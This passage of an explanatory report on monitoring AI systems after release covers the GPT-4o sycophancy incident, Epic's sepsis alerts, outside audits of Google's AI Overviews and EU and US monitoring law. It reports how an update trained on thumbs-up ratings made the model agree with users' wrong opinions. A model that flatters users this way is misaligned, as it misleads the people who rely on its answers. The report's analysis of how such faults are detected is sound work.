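Approval rises by 20 percentage points while wrong answers more than triple. If a thumbs-up counts as acceptance, the wrong-acceptance rate, *w*, stays at 90%, but the accepted-wrong rate, *r*, rises from 18% to 63%. A larger A/B test would only measure the rise in approval more precisely. If the company also trains the model on thumbs-up ratings, the A/B test is not an independent check, because it rewards the same mistake as the training.

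To find such errors, someone other than the user has to check the answers. A team could ask a model each factual question twice, once neutrally and once with a wrong opinion included, and count how often the opinion changes the answer. After the incident, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

OpenAI noticed the problem soon after releasing the update. It monitored early use, user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday started restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. User feedback had helped cause the problem and also helped detect it. Written complaints can describe a problem that a count of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings hides, but OpenAI doesn't say how much each signal contributed.

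OpenAI also committed to letting testers' doubts block a release even when the measurements look good. This will sometimes delay a sound update. One incident is not enough to tell how often such doubts are justified.

### A sepsis alarm switched off in the pandemic

In April 2020, the University of Michigan switched off alerts from Epic's sepsis model after nurses reported that there were too many. It had admitted its first patient with COVID-19 three to four weeks earlier. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call the alerts spurious and explain that the pandemic changed the relationship between bacterial sepsis and fever, which the model relied on.

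Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) calculated the 43% rise in alerts that Davis and colleagues link to the shutdown, but they did so later, so that figure did not prompt it. Their paper, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, covers the model's alerts across four health systems, including Michigan's. Alerts rose from 953 a day in the week three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case to 1,363 a day in the week three weeks after it. The number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634, so the share who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

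Some of that increase came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, which left a sicker group of patients. But even if none of the patients missing from the wards would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would give a rate of only 14%. The rest of the rise must have come from new or sicker patients, from false alerts or from both. Wong and colleagues didn't measure the model's accuracy, so they can't say how many of the extra alerts were wrong.

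The nurses' reports probably revealed the problem about as quickly as an automatic count would have. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert was 9% or 10% in the eight weeks before the first case. It reached 11% in the second week after the case and 15% in the third, just before Michigan acted. With a weekly chart, the hospital might have noticed the rise a few days sooner. At smaller hospitals the share changed less consistently, so a chart of the overall average could have been misleading there.

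Nurses are well placed to notice extra alerts because each one interrupts them. They are less likely to notice when a model fails to flag a patient who needs help, so if the same model had begun to miss cases, complaints would probably have come later, if at all. Switching it off also removed any correct warnings it was still giving. Finlayson and colleagues therefore recommend combining staff reports with routine monitoring of accuracy, and telling staff what happened to the concerns they raised.

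### Outside audits of Google's AI Overviews

Researchers outside a company can test its consumer products by using them as the public does. In 2025 and 2026, several teams did this with AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google displays above its search results.

The start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews for *The New York Times* on 4,326 factual questions with known answers. The share of wrong answers fell from 15% in October 2025 to 9% in February 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, according to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times article.

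The answers also became harder to check. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, compares the two versions on 158 questions for which Oumi could retrieve the cited text both times. Overviews that gave the right answer but also made a claim their sources didn't support rose from 37% to 56% of the total. If the two sets are treated as separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for that increase is about 8 to 30 percentage points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Users who follow the links to check an answer will find less help there than before. This could cancel the gain from the upgrade if it made people accept a larger share of errors, but Oumi didn't test what users accepted.

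Google objected that some of the questions, which come from OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark, have wrong official answers, and that the questions don't resemble real searches. It also objected to using one AI to grade another. Webb replies that Gemini scores within about 3% on a corrected version of the benchmark. The objection about real searches is stronger, because ordinary searches are probably easier. Ortiz writes in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that the benchmark's writers had to choose questions that made an older OpenAI model give false answers.

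The newspaper's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour is probably too high, because it applies the error rate to all of Google's 5 trillion searches a year, and many searches produce no overview. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found overviews for 13.7% of 55,393 trending searches. If that share and a 9% error rate applied to all searches, Google would give about 7 million wrong answers an hour. Neither sample represents all searches, so this too is a rough guess.

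Xu and colleagues also split the overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages didn't support 11.0% of them. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues tested 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and estimated that about 43% of cited statements lacked support. The health audit used much harder questions and the two teams used different AI graders, so the higher figure doesn't show that Google's product got worse over the summer.

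In the health audit, how well the sources supported an overview had no relationship with how accurate and complete it was by doctors' standards. Checking only citations would therefore be a poor substitute for checking the answers.

An audit's results also depend on how it checks for errors. When the grader applied a general rule that an overview should contain no incorrect facts, 93.4% of overviews passed. For 2,065 of the questions, doctors had listed specific wrong or potentially harmful claims that answers should avoid, such as advice to check a drug's level every two weeks when it could become toxic within days. On those questions, 22.2% of overviews made at least one such claim, and some of these had passed the general check. A team that used only the general check would have missed many of the most serious errors.

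An easier check is to look for disagreement between two answers on the same page. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,508 searches about baby care and pregnancy. When Google showed both an overview and a featured snippet (an older kind of highlighted answer), the two were inconsistent in 33% of cases. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so a company can find these errors without knowing the right answer, but it will miss errors that both answers share.

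### Which signal caught which fault

Nearly all the faults in the table came to light through people who used the product.

| Fault | Checks that missed it | What revealed it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: misrouted requests | Benchmarks, spot checks, trial releases | Investigation prompted by user reports | 30 days to first fix |
| Claude: corrupted text | The same | The same investigation | 8 days to fix |
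| Claude: faulty word selection | The same | The same investigation, plus later user reports | About 9 to 18 days to fix |
| Claude Code: lower effort | None; tests showed a small loss, which Anthropic accepted | User reports | 34 days to reversal |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | Code reviews, software tests, staff use | User reports | 15 days to fix |
| Claude Code: short replies | Weeks of internal tests | Wider evaluations during the investigation | 4 days to reversal |
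| GPT-4o: sycophancy | Offline evaluations, A/B tests | Early use and feedback; some testers had doubts beforehand | About 3 days to detection |
| Sepsis model: too many alerts | No automatic check reported | Nurses' reports | 3 to 4 weeks from first COVID-19 patient to shutdown |
| AI Overviews: less support from sources | Google's own checks unknown | Outside audit | Found on a retest four months later |

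None of the published accounts of these checks compares demographic groups, though the companies may have done so privately. Anthropic broke down the misrouting by model and by the service through which customers reached Claude, and Wong and colleagues compared hospitals. Xu and colleagues ran every search from a fresh browser profile in one part of the United States, which kept earlier searches from affecting the results but also removed any difference between users. Davis and colleagues compared their surgical models across race and sex, but in a retrospective study rather than a check on a product in use.

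Relying on complaints could create a gap between groups. Suppose a fault affects 5,000 experts and 5,000 beginners, and one in 100 experts reports it but only one in 1,000 beginners does. The company receives 50 reports from experts and five from beginners. If the fault affected only the beginners, the company would receive only five reports, which staff could easily mistake for routine complaints.

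In an audit of AI Overviews, Xu and colleagues got an overview for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of other searches. They suggest that less experienced searchers could see more AI-written answers than others because they may be more likely to type full questions, but the study had no data on users to test this.

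## What must be monitored by law?

The European Union imposes the broadest legal duties to monitor AI after release, but it has postponed the main ones until December 2027 or later. The United States relies on local laws, federal guidance and court settlements. None of the rules discussed here requires anyone to measure *w*, the share of wrong outputs that users accept.

### Which European duties apply now

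Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These are either part of products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, or used for purposes the Act lists, such as hiring and biometric identification. General chatbots and coding agents usually fall outside these duties. The Act calls the company that supplies a system its provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

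In July 2026 the EU changed the timetable through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus.

| Duty | Who must act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Provider | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Monitoring during use (Article 26) | Deployer | The same dates |
| New assessment after a substantial modification (Article 43(4)) | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
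| Monitoring after release (Article 72) | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Reports of serious incidents (Article 73) | Mainly the provider | 2 August 2026 |

The last three duties already formally apply, because the amendments postponed only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. But those sections define which systems count as high-risk and set the standards that providers must monitor against. Until those sections apply, it is hard to see how a regulator could enforce the other duties.

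Systems that reach the market before the new dates stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption could give a company a reason to leave an old model unchanged even as the conditions in which it is used change.

A weaker duty applies now to all AI systems. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. The first trial of AI-trained doctors in Pakistan suggested that training alone may not keep *w* low.

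### Awareness of over-reliance

Article 14 of the Act (European Commission edition) is the only one of these rules that mentions over-reliance. Providers must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, and to override or stop the system.

Awareness is a low standard, since the students in Skitka's flight experiment knew that their computer aid could err and still followed most of its wrong instructions. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. It also examines how hard the duty will be to enforce. A regulator could more easily check what share of planted errors users catch, but a provider with a target to meet would have a reason to plant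 easy ones.

Deployers are better placed to measure *w* because their own staff decide which outputs to accept. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If those instructions don't mention accepted errors, a deployer could probably comply without counting them. If deployers have reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must also suspend it and inform the authorities.

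They must keep the system's logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is long enough to check a prediction about the next 90 days. But a lender that kept its logs for only six months would often delete them before it knew which borrowers would default.

The Act is stricter about biometric identification. Under Article 14, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt the police from this requirement as disproportionate. Two reviewers can still make the same mistake, because a wrongly matched person resembles the culprit. Article 26 also bars police from basing a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone solely on a match from recorded images. A match plus a photo line-up might satisfy that rule, but would not satisfy Detroit's stricter one.

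### Errors, modifications and gaps between groups

Article 72 comes closest to requiring a team to track *e*. Providers must collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's standards, which cover accuracy and bias. But the article doesn't specify which rates to measure, how many outputs to check or how large a change should prompt a review. The Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first postponed duties begin.

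Article 43 requires a provider to have its system assessed again after a "substantial modification". Recital 128, an explanatory note in the Act, describes this as a change of purpose or a change that may affect whether the system complies, such as a new operating system. Changes to a system that continues to learn are exempt if the provider specified and assessed them in advance. For most listed uses, the provider does the assessment itself.

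This rule would miss much of the drift described earlier, because a change in patients or house prices doesn't modify the system. It might also miss faults like the one after the mammography equipment update, which didn't change the AI.

Article 73 applies only after a serious incident, and most accepted errors would never qualify as one. Providers must report a serious incident as soon as they establish a likely link to their system, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the July 2026 amendments.

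The amendments also make it easier to look for gaps between groups. Providers and deployers of any AI system may now process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, if they strictly need it to detect and correct serious bias and if they follow strict safeguards. Only providers of high-risk systems will be required to look for bias, once the postponed standards apply.

An organisation must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first. This safeguard could make fairness drift harder to track, because the organisation may have to collect the data again to find out whether the gap has reopened a year later.

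### Local laws and federal guidance in the United States

Under New York City law, employers may use an automated hiring tool only if it has had an independent bias audit within the previous year, as Liu explains. The city has enforced the law since July 2023. The audit looks for gaps between groups of candidates, so it wouldn't necessarily show whether recruiters catch the tool's mistakes.

Colorado went further in 2024 with a law that required organisations to assess the impact of a high-risk system when they deployed it, every year after that, and within 90 days of a substantial modification. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 and removes the duties to assess impact and manage risk. The new law mainly requires organisations to tell people that AI is involved, explain unfavourable outcomes and provide human review.

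Human review can correct individual errors, but it is a poor way to measure an error rate. People seldom contest a mistake in their favour, and some won't know that a decision against them was wrong. To find out whether reviews work, the state could have reviewers judge a random sample of cases without seeing the tool's output.

Federal bodies encourage monitoring, mainly through guidance. According to Dolin and colleagues (2025), the FDA's guidance on medical software emphasises ongoing evaluation, including prospective and statistically valid monitoring of performance in real use. Such guidance is not binding, which may help explain why so few medical AI tools have a public surveillance plan. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also treats monitoring after release as central to its AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary for companies.

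### What courts have required

Court settlements can impose more specific duties, but only on the companies involved. Liu describes two.

SafeRent Solutions, which scores rental applicants, agreed in a November 2024 settlement to have a third party validate any new screening score before using it. This could stop a faulty score from reaching landlords, but a single check can't detect errors that develop later.

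Meta's June 2022 settlement with the US government required the company to report to an independent reviewer every four months on whether its ad delivery met numerical targets, and provided for court oversight through June 2026. The reports covered differences in which groups saw advertisements, so they measured neither *e* nor *w*. But the settlement shows that a court can set a numerical limit on a gap and have an outsider check it several times a year.

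### Should the calendar decide when to audit?

Liu objects that these rules tie audits to fixed dates or to changes in the system, even though fairness can change because the market moves. In Cook County's southern suburbs, the price slope moved by nearly a fifth between reassessments, while every assessed value stayed the same. A rule that requires audits only after a system is modified would not have prompted one. Systems can go unchanged for much longer than Cook County's three years. The credit-score models that US mortgage lenders had to use dated from the early 2000s, and their replacements were not approved until 2022.

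Liu suggests using a cheap measurement to decide when to run a full audit. In Cook County, anyone with the sales records can calculate the ratio of assessed value to sale price for different parts of the market at any time. The county would call an audit when these ratios move apart. A fast-moving market would then be audited more often than a slow one, where audits on a fixed schedule may waste money. Liu presents this as an idea to explore and has not shown that it works better than auditing on fixed dates.

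The idea suits property tax because home sales provide the labels for free, but teams in other fields may have to pay for them. With 200 audited outputs a week, the cumulative-sum chart described earlier detects a rise in errors from 5% to 8% in about four and a half weeks. An annual audit would come 26 weeks after the rise on average, about six times as long, if the rise is equally likely to begin at any time. But the chart needs 10,400 labelled outputs a year, about ten times the roughly 1,060 that the audit needs for an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

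For some tools, the right measurement doesn't exist. Like the lender described earlier, an employer never learns how most of the applicants it rejected would have done in the job. It could track changes in the mix of applicants instead, but such changes in a tool's inputs often do no harm.

Fixed dates are also easier to enforce. A regulator can tell that an annual audit is late without seeing the company's data. To enforce a trigger based on market movements, the regulator would have to decide which groups to compare and how large a difference matters. A company that made those choices itself could hide a problem. Suppose homes in one neighbourhood have an average ratio of 0.80 and homes in another have 1.00. If the company draws two larger districts, each with equal numbers of homes from both neighbourhoods, both districts average 0.90 and the trigger never fires.

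Companies can also exploit fixed audit dates by holding back a risky update until the day after the audit. The new version could then run for almost a year without an audit. Colorado's 2024 rule would have limited that period to 90 days for substantial modifications. Unannounced audits would also help, but they are harder to arrange if the company has to hire the auditor.

Neither approach detects over-reliance unless someone measures it. If users check outputs less while the market and the model stay the same, Liu's ratios won't change. An annual audit would still take place, but it would find the problem only if it sampled outputs that users had accepted.

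A law could combine the two approaches by setting a maximum interval between audits and letting a market signal bring the next audit forward, but never delay it. Companies would still face a deadline that regulators can easily check, and a faulty signal would at worst cause an unnecessary audit or leave the ordinary schedule in place. Regulators should choose the signal and, where possible, calculate it from data the company doesn't control.

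Rotalinti and colleagues, a working group hosted by the UK medicines regulator, recommend judging drift by its speed, size, cause and effect on patients. This is a starting point for deciding which signals matter, but a regulator would still have to turn these criteria into numerical limits, and a limit set for a sepsis alarm would be of little use for a tool that predicts house prices. The European Commission could include example limits for different kinds of system in the monitoring template due in 2027, although providers would be free to ignore them.
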